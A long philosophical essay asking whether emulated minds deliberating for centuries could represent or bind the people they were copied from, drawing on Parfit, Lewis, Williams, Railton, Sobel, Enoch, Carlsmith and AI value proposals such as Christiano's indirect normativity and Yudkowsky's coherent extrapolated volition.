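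People who believe in moral knowledge may hope for convergence, since mathematicians who start with different hunches end up accepting the same proofs. But two communities living in identical simulated towns might agree because they had adapted to the same surroundings. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) argues that new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations. Hanson's October 2026 post on the subject, *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, opens by imagining a large group of elites from 1700 who receive today's technology and wealth and learn new facts. If they came to accept today's morals, it would be hard to tell whether better arguments had persuaded them or they had just grown used to being rich.

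A second possibility is that the initial differences persist. Emulations who arrive devout stay devout, utilitarians stay utilitarians, and each camp refines its position without winning over the others. The lottery then matters a great deal, because it set the camps' proportions. This outcome would best preserve the sample's resemblance to the population, but it would disappoint anyone who wanted the deliberation to settle something.

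The third possibility is that the whole group drifts to an arbitrary place. Suppose the community's average moves by a random amount each year, typically a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale, and each year's step has nothing to do with the last. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time:

typical distance = 0.1 × √years

That gives 0.7 points after 50 years and 1.7 after 300. Now suppose that something, such as evidence or needs that all humans share, also pulls the average 2 percent of the way back towards a fixed value each year. The average then typically stays within about half a point of that value, however long the deliberation lasts. Whether such a pull exists matters more than whether the 500 have one century or three. It probably exists on questions with practical consequences, because people who get them wrong run into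 trouble. It is less obvious what would correct a community that was mistaken about the value of distant future lives.

Drift and convergence look alike from inside a single community, since in both cases the members may end up agreeing. An outside observer would need more communities to tell them apart:

| Pattern | Communities with the same starting views | Communities with different starting views |
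|---|---|---|
| Convergence | End in the same place | End in the same place |
| Persistent differences | End in the same place | End apart, in line with where they started |
| Drift | End apart | End apart, whatever their starting views |

Real deliberation could produce different patterns on different questions. The 500 might come to agree about slavery, stay divided about God, and drift in their views on how to use the resources of other galaxies.

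### Growing old as software

Someone copied at 45 would be 345 by the end of the deliberation, and Hanson doubts that a mind can work well for that long. He thinks that brains, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, lose flexibility as they gain experience, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones for work and would have to retire. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he put retirement at roughly one subjective century, because by then emulations' minds would be too fragile. By either estimate, the 500 would give their final answer at or beyond retirement age.

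In Hanson's account this ageing comes from learning, so better hardware would not help. Lemire (2015) states the idea as a general law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. He contrasts this with "bit rot", in which unmaintained software loses its usefulness because the systems around it have changed. The 500 would be fully exposed to Hanson's kind of ageing but would hardly suffer from bit rot, since less than four months would pass in the outside world before they finished.

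The evidence for that kind of change is mostly analogy. Large programs become hard to modify, but that may be because many programmers have patched them in a hurry, and the idea that brains fail in the same way is a guess. Elderly humans are a poor guide too, because their bodies wear out as they gain experience. The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* describes research that valued capacities such as moral reasoning and emotional intelligence alongside cognitive abilities, and found the best overall balance at about 55 to 60, decades after the peak in processing speed and abstract thinking. Nobody knows what would happen to that balance in a mind that kept gaining experience without a failing body. Hanson is also predicting who will hold a job in a fiercely competitive economy, and a person who is too set in her ways to learn a new trade can still be a good judge of what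 matters.

If Hanson is right, though, later centuries add less than earlier ones. Suppose the correlation with starting views falls by 2 percent in the first year, but the yearly loss itself shrinks by 2 percent each year as minds become less flexible. The correlation then levels off at about 0.37. An observer might attribute this to deep conviction, when the emulations had merely lost the ability to change. Arguments that came up early would have most of the influence, and few people would still be able to take in a better one raised in the year 250.

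Memory is another limit. No one is known to have lived past 122, so nobody knows how much of 300 years a brain can retain. The emulations could write everything down, but reading their own arguments from two centuries ago would be much like reading a stranger's. They might keep a conclusion after forgetting what had persuaded them, or reopen a question they had settled for good reasons. Their memories of life before the copying might also fade, and these are the only first-hand knowledge the 500 have of the people they are meant to represent. It is a separate question whether an emulation that has forgotten most of the original's life is still the same person.

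The emulations would also experience few events from the outside world. At a thousand times normal speed, a daily newspaper would reach them once every 2.7 of their years, and about 110 issues would cover the entire deliberation. Living people revise their opinions partly because of wars, elections, inventions and disasters. The 500 would have only the events of their own community, such as a quarrel, a fashionable book or the retirement of a famous teacher. The title of Hanson's September 2026 post, *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, comes close to describing a small, comfortable society that tries out moral ideas without having to live by most of them.

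Living as software could also push everyone's values in the same direction. Oesterheld lists ways it might change the values of emulations. They might care more about animals than humans do, because they have no need to farm animals or test drugs on them, and people tend to bring their attitudes into line with their conduct. They might care less about suffering in others, because they would suffer little themselves. They might also care less about preserving nature, because they could visit virtual parks and would have little fear that destroying nature would destroy them. Oesterheld thinks such arguments should shift anyone's probabilities by a few percentage points at most. Many of his other examples depend on employers selecting the most productive minds, which the case of the 500 excludes, but these three don't depend on selection. They would change the average without changing how people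 rank relative to one another, and parallel communities would all change in the same direction.

### Christiano's simulated deliberator

Several of these worries came up in 2012, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using one simulated person's reflection to define a goal for an AI. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered the proposal as the first precisely specified goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not regard it as an adequate way to control AI. His summary on the forum LessWrong, *formalizing value extrapolation*, describes an AI adopting whatever values an emulated human would eventually decide on in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources. The AI could reason about the likely result without running the simulation, and might be confident, for instance, that the person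 would not come out in favour of torture. Christiano thought it sensible, with catastrophe threatening, to leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

One reader asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on a single moral question. Such a person might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a deliberator with unlimited computing power would first create an extremely pleasant place to work, and then create companions, who might be copies of the deliberator, emulations of other people, or people from simulated worlds.

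This deals with the loneliness but allows path dependence. The same reader answered that early decisions about the environment would affect later ones, so the outcome could be chaotic. The reader added that making a world for oneself might change a person as much as an untested psychedelic drug. Someone who could have any pleasure on demand might also put off the question indefinitely. Another reader objected that the first person would have to keep their own values from drifting the whole time while organising a society of emulations that did not drift either, which the reader thought far too hard for one person.

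The 500 avoid the worst of this because they start with company, libraries and a working environment. But someone has to design that environment, so the organisers, rather than the deliberators, make the early choices that might steer the deliberation.

Christiano suggested that a person who discovered they were living in a hypothetical situation might revise their view of whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. No design would prevent this kind of change among the 500, who would make a similar discovery on the first morning, when they learned that they were software. A further objection on the same page is that, if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might tell the AI to look after them instead of the biological humans outside. Such selfishness could bias every answer the 500 gave about how to share resources between biological and digital people.

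Christiano's proposal starts from one brain rather than a representative sample. That would be good enough if reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. If initial differences persist, the choice of person largely decides the answer, and choosing 500 people by lottery is a real improvement. The lottery protects much less against drift, because chance events that sway a whole community do not average out among its members.

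## Whether the deliberator is still the person who was copied

An advocate of the proposal could agree that the emulations no longer resemble their originals but say this doesn't matter, because each emulation *is* its original. A woman who supported the death penalty at 20 and opposes it at 60 still speaks for herself. Likewise, if Maria's emulation is Maria, its answer after 300 years is what Maria came to think, even if it looks strange to her now.

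The argument runs as follows:

1. On the first morning, the emulation is the same person as Maria.
2. The emulation that answers after 300 years is the same person as the one that woke on the first morning.
3. A person's considered later decision replaces her earlier opinions and binds her.
4. The emulation's answer is therefore Maria's own decision, and it binds her.

### Connectedness and continuity

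The effect of time is easier to see without the copying, so suppose Maria herself lives through the 300 years in a body that doesn't age. Whether the woman at the end is still Maria depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, answered in terms of direct psychological links. A memory links a person to an earlier experience, an intention links her to a later action, and a lasting character trait links the occasions on which she shows it. Two times in her life are connected when such links hold between them. Connectedness is a matter of degree because the links can vary in number and strength. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of links. If Parfit cannot remember a certain day, he is not connected to it by memory, but there is still continuity of memory if on each day since then he remembered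 the day before.

Suppose that Maria loses 3 percent of her remaining links to the first morning each year, and that any two neighbouring years of her life are equally closely linked. Then

connectedness after *t* years = 0.97^*t*

| Years since the first morning | Links to the first morning | Links to the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 74% | 97% |
| 50 | 22% | 97% |
| 100 | 5% | 97% |
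| 300 | 0.01% | 97% |

The deliberator is as closely connected to their self of a year earlier in the last year as in the first, so continuity holds throughout. But if 3 percent of the remaining direct connections to the original person are lost each year, only about one in 9,300 is left after 300 years. The 3 percent rate is illustrative. If some traits never faded, as the studies of adults' attitudes leave possible, connectedness would level off above zero.

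Keeping a diary would not save the lost memories. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, defines a broader kind of memory, "q-memory", which could be of someone else's experience. A q-memory is a belief about a past experience that seems like a memory. Someone must have had the experience, and the belief must depend on it in the way memories do. A woman who reads about her wedding in a 200-year-old diary learns that it happened, but she does not remember it even in this broad sense.

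Parfit compares a person to a nation. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and institutions, they have no further fact to discover about whether the English nation survived. He calls the corresponding view of persons the Complex View. On the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact that holds completely or not at all, whatever happens to memory and character. Parfit (1982) lists Locke and Hume among his allies but concedes that most people who have thought about the question take the Simple View.

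### Methuselah

The American philosopher David Lewis considered a single life in which connectedness runs out. In his example, the biblical Methuselah lives for 969 years, and his memories and opinions at any age have almost vanished 150 years later. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, quotes Lewis as wanting to make it "literally true that he will be a different person" by then.

Lewis thought of a life as a series of short stages. *Survival and Identity*, a summary of his paper of the same name, explains that a person is a set of stages that are all suitably related to one another, and to which no further stage could be added. A chain in which each stage is related only to the next is not enough. For simplicity, Lewis supposed that stages more than 137 years apart are never related in this way. Every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is then a person, so his life contains a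 great many overlapping people.

By the same rule, if Maria is 45 on the first morning, no person who exists that morning lasts beyond her 182nd birthday. The person who answers when Maria is 345 began when she was 208, 163 years into the deliberation. The emulation's answer would then come from somebody who did not exist when the deliberation started, and the argument from identity would fail at its second step.

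Parfit thinks Lewis conflates two claims. "He will be a different person" usually means that the same man will have changed a great deal. The claim that he will be somebody else is much stronger, and Parfit thinks it requires a break in continuity. *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001), which argues against Lewis, says that on the standard psychological theory, too, identity can continue after connectedness ends.

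Parfit seems right about how people use the words, and if so, the 345-year-old woman is still Maria. But she could be Maria without sharing any of her memories, plans or convictions, and it is hard to see why so weak a connection should give her much authority. Parfit (1971), in *On "The Importance of Self-Identity"*, suggests that people may be justified in not identifying with themselves at another time if the connections are weak enough. Maria at 45 could reasonably not identify with herself at 345.

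### The Makropulos case

Perhaps Maria could avoid this by changing very little. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to doubt that this would be better. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir of life and remains 42 for 300 years. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to drink the elixir again, and dies.

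Williams argued that people keep going because they have desires that give them a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. A person with a fixed character will eventually satisfy or exhaust these desires. She could acquire new ones by becoming a different sort of person, but it is unclear why she should want that future now, since it may have little to do with anything she currently cares about. Williams meant to show that endless life would not be desirable, and he did not claim that Elina had turned into somebody else.

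The philosopher Samuel Scheffler says the argument applies to long lives as well as endless ones. An essay on his criticism of Williams, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), adds that nobody knows whether a real person would feel as Elina does after 342 years. She also had to hide her age and outlive everyone she loved, whereas the 500 would have lasting company and a shared task.

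Even so, the case describes a real risk for them. An emulation whose character hardly changes may stop caring about the question it was asked to answer, and one that keeps finding new concerns may do so by losing the old ones. If the 500 reported after three centuries that very little matters, the living would want to know whether they had reached that view through argument or weariness.

### What copying adds

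The example so far has assumed that Maria lives through the 300 years in her own body, but in the proposal a simulated copy lives through them instead. After the scan, one woman wakes in a hospital bed and another in a simulated town. Both remember Maria's wedding, but they begin to diverge at once because they see and hear different things.

Parfit describes a similar pair in his Branch-Line case. A machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, and the man then learns that he is about to die. In the passage that *Persons in Prospect* quotes, the replica consoles him by videophone, promising to care for his wife and children and finish his book. The replica has all his drafts and intentions, but Parfit notes that it feels nothing when the man pinches himself.

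Identity cannot hold between one person and two. If the woman in the bed and the emulation were both the person whom the technicians scanned, they would be the same person as each other, yet one can be asleep while the other is reading. The main theories of identity deal with this in different ways:

| Theory | Is the emulation the person who entered the scanner? | Is it still that person after 300 years? |
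|---|---|---|
| Sameness of body | No | No |
| Psychological continuity without branching | No, because the woman in the bed also continues her | No |
| Lewis's overlapping persons | Two people entered the scanner, and the emulation is one of them | No, if connectedness has run out |
| The Simple View | Yes or no, with nothing in between | The same answer as before |

The no-branching theory comes from *Personal Identity*, where Parfit counts two people as the same if they are psychologically continuous and no one else alive at the same time as either is continuous with the other. He adds that bodily identity might be enough on other grounds, in which case the woman in the bed would still be Maria. He also insists that failing this test need not be a loss, because he thinks what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness. When a person divides, the existence of each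 resulting person can therefore be as good as survival for the original.

In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis discusses a kind of survival insurance, in which technicians record your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, play the latest recording into a fresh body. Lewis holds that different people can share stages, so he says that two people live the same life until the moment of recording, after which one dies and the other carries on. Before the recording, neither could have a separate wish to survive, because they shared every thought. They could share only a weak wish that at least one of them survive, or a strong wish that both survive. The insurance satisfies only the weak wish, and Lewis suggests that anyone who would be fairly content with it has mainly that wish.

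On the Simple View, the person who entered the scanner might wake up in the simulated town, leaving a stranger with her memories in the hospital bed. No test could rule this out. But the emulation would then be a different person from the woman in the bed, and its decisions would not be hers.

The emulation is therefore not the same person as the woman now living outside under any of these theories. Parfit considered the view that a person who divides becomes one person with two bodies and a divided mind, but rejected it. That view would not help the advocate much anyway, since a person whose mind is divided on a question has not yet decided it.

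The case for identity would be stronger if the scan had destroyed Maria's brain. The emulation would then be her only continuer, and Parfit thinks destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. But no living Maria would remain to be bound by the verdict.

### The young Russian nobleman

The third step of the argument, that later decisions replace earlier opinions, fits ordinary life well. For example, a new will cancels an old one without the younger self's permission. But Parfit's best-known example on this subject is meant to show that a later self cannot always overrule an earlier one.

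A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and wants her to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

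Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the older man's judgment, so he is unlike a smoker begging for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But the wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, that only he could release her, and that he no longer exists. On this view, doing what her husband now asks would betray the young man.

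The example is persuasive partly because most readers admire the young man's ideals. Suppose a selfish young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and in middle age he becomes generous. Few people would want her to keep that promise out of loyalty to his earlier self. Parfit says only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit allows, and that his world might be much harder to live in.

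Maria's position is stronger than the young nobleman's because she still exists and can say what she thinks. In clock time, her opinion is just as recent as the emulation's. Both women continue the life of the person who entered the scanner, Maria for three and a half months and the emulation for 300 subjective years. If only the later decision counts, Maria can make hers the day after the emulation gives its answer.

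### Changing one's mind for one's own reasons

Defenders of the argument from identity can object that counting links treats every change alike. A person who gives up a belief because she has found a flaw in it is acting on her own standards of evidence and her wish to be right. If a stroke removed the same belief, the change would have nothing to do with what she cared about. She might therefore remain the same person if she reasoned her way to the change but not if an accident caused it, even if she ended up with the same opinions.

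When Parfit discusses whether people still deserve punishment for crimes they committed long ago, he says that on most views we would need to know what caused any change in their character. He also observes that many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits and desires, and that only the very self-satisfied would think of such changes as death.

A conversion that Maria would have dreaded is a harder test. Suppose she prays every day and thinks losing her faith would be the worst thing that could happen to her. In the 80th year, after decades of honest argument about why God would allow suffering, her emulation loses its faith and feels no regret. Parfit quotes Proust on this kind of fear. Proust says we dread losing the people we love, and dread even more that we will stop minding the loss, which would be a kind of death followed by resurrection as a different self.

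The reasoned conversion preserves more of Maria than a software fault that removed the same belief overnight would. After the conversion, the emulation remembers having believed, can explain why it stopped, and still has the honesty that made it listen to the objections. Maria's dread of the change does not prove that the unbeliever would be someone else, because people often fear what they themselves might become, and she would hardly feel the same horror at a stranger's loss of faith.

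But the reasoning expressed only some of Maria's values. If she thinks of doubt as a temptation to resist, the emulation followed her curiosity at the expense of her loyalty, and she may not accept that curiosity should have settled the matter. The problem grows over time because standards of reasoning can change too. Each revision may look sensible by the previous year's standards, even if Maria would find the final year's standards absurd. This is continuity without connectedness again, now in the standards that were supposed to preserve her identity. Reasoned change preserves a person better than accidental change does over a few years, but it may not preserve her over 300.

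### Representatives are usually other people

Any claim the emulations have to represent their originals does not depend on their being the same people. A member of parliament can represent her constituents, and a lawyer his client, without being the same person as them. People need representatives because they cannot do everything themselves, and they nearly always choose somebody else.

An emulation that changes its mind as Maria would have is also evidence of what she would have come to think, whether or not it is Maria. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum likewise separates the question of whether an emulation reproduces someone's psychology from whether it is that person, and points out that emulation could succeed for some purposes without preserving identity.

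A binding agreement does not require the emulation to be the same person as Maria, either. Before the scan, she could promise to accept whatever it decided, just as two companies in a dispute promise to accept an arbitrator's ruling. Any obligation would come from her promise, so it would be the same if she had promised to accept a stranger's decision.

Identity matters only to the claim that the emulation's verdict binds Maria because it is her own later decision. That claim fails while Maria is alive and has not made that decision. Even if it succeeded, the emulations' verdicts would bind only the 500 people the technicians copied, because the other eight billion would have no later selves in the simulation.

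## Idealised successors and their authority over present people

Advice can be worth following even when it comes from someone else, so an advocate of the proposal could give up the claim that Maria's emulation is Maria. The advocate could instead treat it as her idealised successor, the better informed and more reflective person she would become through a specified process. Many philosophers hold that what is good for someone depends on what their idealised successor would want for them. If they are right, the changes that stopped the 500 from resembling the public might give the 500 more authority, because they have learned and thought about things that living people have not.

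### Advice from a better informed self

People's actual desires are an unreliable guide to what is good for them. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes Dave, a lonely man who would be much happier with a cat but has never thought of getting one. A cat would be good for Dave if his good depends on what he would want with full information, but not if it depends on what he wants now.

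The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version of this idea in 1986, in a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. Railton starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines a version of him, A+, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of his own mind, body, history and circumstances. To find out what is good for A, we ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's position.

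We ask A+, the fully informed version of A, what he wants for A rather than for himself, because full information changes what a person needs. For example, A might have use for an encyclopedia even though A+ does not. Philosophers call the mistake of overlooking such changes the conditional fallacy.

The philosopher Michael Smith made a similar proposal about reasons for action. He uses the example of a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A calm, fully rational version of him would go over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court. Smith thinks people have reason to do what their idealised selves would advise them to do, rather than what those selves would do themselves.

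When support for keeping humanity's biological form falls from 70 to 20 percent among the 500 emulations, they might be describing what they want for themselves after three centuries as software. They might still want their originals, who have bodies, jobs and perhaps 40 years left to live, to stay as they are. To find out, the organisers would have to ask the emulations explicitly what they want for their originals.

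Maria's emulation might advise her to give up something she now values. On Railton's theory, this disagreement may show that Maria is mistaken about her own good, provided the emulation changed its mind because it learned more and reasoned better. The disagreement would count against the emulation's authority if that authority depended on resembling her.

Railton's theory supports the 500 less than it first appears to. It concerns what is good for one person, whereas the 500 have to say what humanity should value. A+ also knows everything about A's life, while the emulation's memories of Maria's life may have faded. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* defends the adviser model by arguing that it is tied so closely to the actual person's psychology that it yields only reasons connected with that person's motivation. Three centuries of change could weaken the emulation's tie to Maria's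 psychology.

### Whether one mind can compare every life

An adviser with full information would need to know what each life open to Maria would be like to live. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable because some experiences depend on not having had others. Someone who has kissed a hundred people, for example, cannot find out what kissing the last of them would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. Similarly, a widely travelled adviser cannot sample the life of a monk who has never known anything but his monastery.

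One way around this would be for the adviser to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the lives would have belonged to people with different tastes and characters, and it is unclear why anyone should trust the preferences of someone who suddenly remembers all of them at once.

Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, argues that anyone judging the lives must do so from a particular point of view, with particular traits, and that the traits that let a person appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A fearless adviser may be unable to see why a quiet life suits a timid person. Rosati also argues, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. If becoming fully informed would give Maria different concerns, it is not obvious why the resulting person's wishes should count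 for her.

*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis, answers part of this by counting personal ideals among a person's motives. Maria may already want to become fairer or braver. If her successor is fairer because Maria wanted to be, its advice does connect with something she cares about. This reply works best for changes Maria hopes for and is weak for those she has never imagined.

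Defenders can also require less of an idealised adviser, who may need only the information that would alter the choice. People choose between careers without living every possible life. If some well-informed versions of Maria preferred teaching and others preferred sailing, perhaps neither life would be better for her. That seems a sensible verdict about careers, but it would be less satisfactory if her successors were divided about whether humanity should exist.

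Sobel also worries that a vastly more capable adviser might see the ordinary person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. An adviser who knew what Maria's life was like would also know how much she enjoyed it, so the adviser might not conclude this. The 500 are more likely to reach this conclusion, because they would be judging ordinary human life from a distance of three centuries.

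Even an adviser who could take in all the facts would have to receive them in some form. Richard Brandt defined a person's good as what she would want after confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. David Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in many forms, which affect people's desires differently. Slaughterhouse statistics, a film shot inside one and a novel about a farming family could all be accurate and still lead the same person to different views on eating meat. Showing Maria all three would not solve this, because she has to see them in some order and at some length. Even if every book in the emulations' library is true, whoever stocks it therefore helps to decide what their successors will want.

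### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asks why theories that base a person's good on her desires should use improved desires instead of her actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out his argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealising a person to fixing a watch. We replace a watch's batteries so that it shows the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery could not make it wrong. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear what improving those desires is meant to achieve.

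Enoch thinks this leaves such theories with a dilemma. If they rely on actual desires, they have absurd implications, such as that marrying an incompatible childhood sweetheart would be good for someone just because she longs to. Relying on improved desires gives better results but seems to assume that there was already a right answer. Enoch admits that his argument does not defeat philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value.

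Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, not the unhappy one she would get. Better information would show whether she wants the actual marriage, without assuming that the marriage is good or bad. He compares this to an ice cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours but need no view about which flavour anyone ought to prefer.

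Sobel's answer is a good one where the missing information is what an option would be like, though Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, his answer gives authority only to changes that come from understanding the options better. Over 300 years, Maria's emulation would also change in ways that don't help it understand what her options would be like for her, such as growing used to living as software, admiring certain friends or tiring of an argument.

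Anyone who believes that facts about value exist independently of what people want can avoid Enoch's problem. On that view, centuries of reflection might make the emulations more accurate about those facts. But a wise stranger could discover the same facts, so it would no longer matter much whether Maria's adviser was *her* successor, or whether the 500 came from a representative sample. Theories that do give Maria's own successor special authority have trouble explaining why she needs a successor.

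### Idealisations that end in different places

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a problem that would remain even if we knew why to idealise. There are many ways to make Maria better informed, and they may produce people with different values. One Maria might live among Buddhists for a decade and then study economics, while another might do the same in the opposite order. If they still disagreed after learning the same facts, and there were no independent truth about value, no fact would show which was Maria's real idealised self.

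Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing between these procedures. One is to find a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they currently value. But a person could know all the facts and still not know how to weigh a simple moral principle against a strong intuition that conflicts with it, and any rule for doing so would itself be a value judgment.

Another way is to let Maria choose the procedure. This fits the idea that her good depends on her, but she may have no settled view about procedures, or may favour one that would make her mistakes permanent. Letting her choose also gives her opinions about procedure priority over everything else she cares about. If she learned that her favourite procedure would turn her against her children, she could reasonably reject it.

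The remaining option, asking which procedure an idealised Maria would choose, is circular. It is like telling a club that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system. It is also not enough that the person produced by a procedure approves of it, since a successful brainwashing would probably pass that test.

Some philosophers hope that the differences would disappear with enough reflection. Smith's earlier theory of moral reasons relied on fully rational people coming to share certain desires. As he explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith now thinks his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about how reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. He looks for a better answer in what it is to be an agent.

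Carlsmith still thinks idealised selves can be useful. Hardly any plausible successor of Maria would want to torture cats, so torturing cats would almost certainly be a mistake by her standards. He would listen to idealised versions of himself as advisers, but trust them less as they became harder to understand. Eventually, he thinks, deferring to such a self stops being a way to discover what one already valued and becomes a decision about what to value. On his view, Maria could study everything her emulation thought and still be entitled to decline its advice.

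### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, applied the idea of an idealised self to all of humanity. He wanted a goal for a superintelligent machine that would not depend on its programmers' moral opinions. He proposed that the machine should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". It should then act where those wishes agree.

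The plan differs from the case of the 500 because the machine would consider everyone, not a sample, and would predict how they would develop without running the process. The plan is also meant as a first step, in which the machine would work out what humanity would want to put in charge and might then replace itself or shut down. But like the 500, the machine would be guided by what people would think under other conditions, and Lafont objects to letting such hypothetical people rule in place of the actual ones.

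Yudkowsky uses three terms to describe what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes:

- Spread is unpredictability. It is large if small accidents would lead Maria to very different conclusions.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. His example is a person who would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

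Distance describes the gap between Maria and her successor better than a count of changed opinions, or of the psychological links that Parfit calls connectedness. A successor might keep most of Maria's memories and habits and still hold one conviction that she could not begin to understand. Yudkowsky distinguishes these cases:

| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example for Maria |
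|---|---|---|
| None | It is her actual decision | She opposes a medical treatment |
| Short | She would readily agree once someone explained it | She learns that the treatment is reversible |
| Medium | She would need long education and argument, and would then find it obvious | After years of study, she changes her mind about which animals can suffer |
| Long | She would find it incomprehensible | Her successor values something for which she has no concept |

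Yudkowsky thinks that distance and spread should weaken a successor's positive instructions faster than its warnings. An 80 percent chance that humanity's remote successors would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, would be a good reason not to destroy all the cheesecake now, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. By the same reasoning, people should listen if the 500 warned against settling distant star systems too soon, but the 500 would need much better evidence to justify telling humanity exactly what to build there.

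This rule seems sound when waiting does little harm. It is less safe when delay does permanent damage, since a warning against using a new vaccine could lead to as many deaths as a bad order. Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing and came to see the rule as a feature of a pleasant society, not necessarily of the machine's starting design, where requiring wide agreement might make early mistakes hard to correct.

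He is much stricter about what people may do for one another. He writes that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are bad at predicting each other's considered wishes and too fond of interfering. He thinks a superintelligent machine calls for different precautions. The 500 are much more like people than like such a machine, since they think as people do and might well enjoy being in charge.

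According to Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the machine should act on matters where people's extrapolated wishes agree, such as preventing a rogue machine from killing everyone, and leave alone those where they conflict, such as pizza toppings. If the wishes agreed on nothing, that would suggest the programmers had chosen a bad way to extrapolate.

How the machine combines people's wishes also matters. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one bargaining scheme, in which everyone has an equal chance of becoming dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for the rest, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, failed negotiations would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01,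 to everyone else. They would be better off accepting an empty future, so the 1 percent could demand nearly everything. A random sample of 500 would include about five such people, however carefully it was drawn.

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an alternative called coherent aggregated volition. A machine would start from people's current goals and beliefs and look for a combined set that was consistent, reasonably compact, supported by the evidence, and as similar as possible to the originals. This idealises people's views somewhat, because it removes contradictions and unsupported beliefs, but it does not require predicting what anyone would become after centuries of growth.

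Goertzel's approach would stay close to people's present values. If 70 percent of people wanted to preserve humanity's biological form, the machine would look for an arrangement that respected this while leaving room for the others, and most people could probably recognise their own concerns in the result. But it would also preserve present moral mistakes that do not rest on a contradiction or a factual error. An example on Arbital has the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. A combination of everyone's values in 1700 would have given weight to support for slavery, and our descendants may think as badly of some of our practices.

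The choice between extrapolation and aggregation depends partly on whether it seems worse to risk leading people to an outcome they would hate or to risk preserving values they ought to outgrow. If the arrangement can be revised, it makes sense to start with something like Goertzel's aggregation proposal and let people develop at their own pace. That argument is weaker for irreversible decisions, because they could lock in today's values permanently.

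### Armstrong's chain

*Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) shows how extrapolation might go wrong through a series of apparently reasonable steps. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines improving himself repeatedly, with each version choosing the values of the next.

Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and more concerned about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more, so he values all sentient creatures equally. Armstrong 4 worries that the boundary of sentience is vague, and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life too, and values everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 finds beauty everywhere and values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and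 damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Each version of Armstrong chose the next, but the original would be appalled by the last, Armstrong 7. He sees no reason to respect Armstrong 7's values simply because they grew out of his own. He points out that torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody would think that gave them authority. When an imaginary critic says that his own wish for improvement leads to Armstrong 7, he answers that he had better change the wish.

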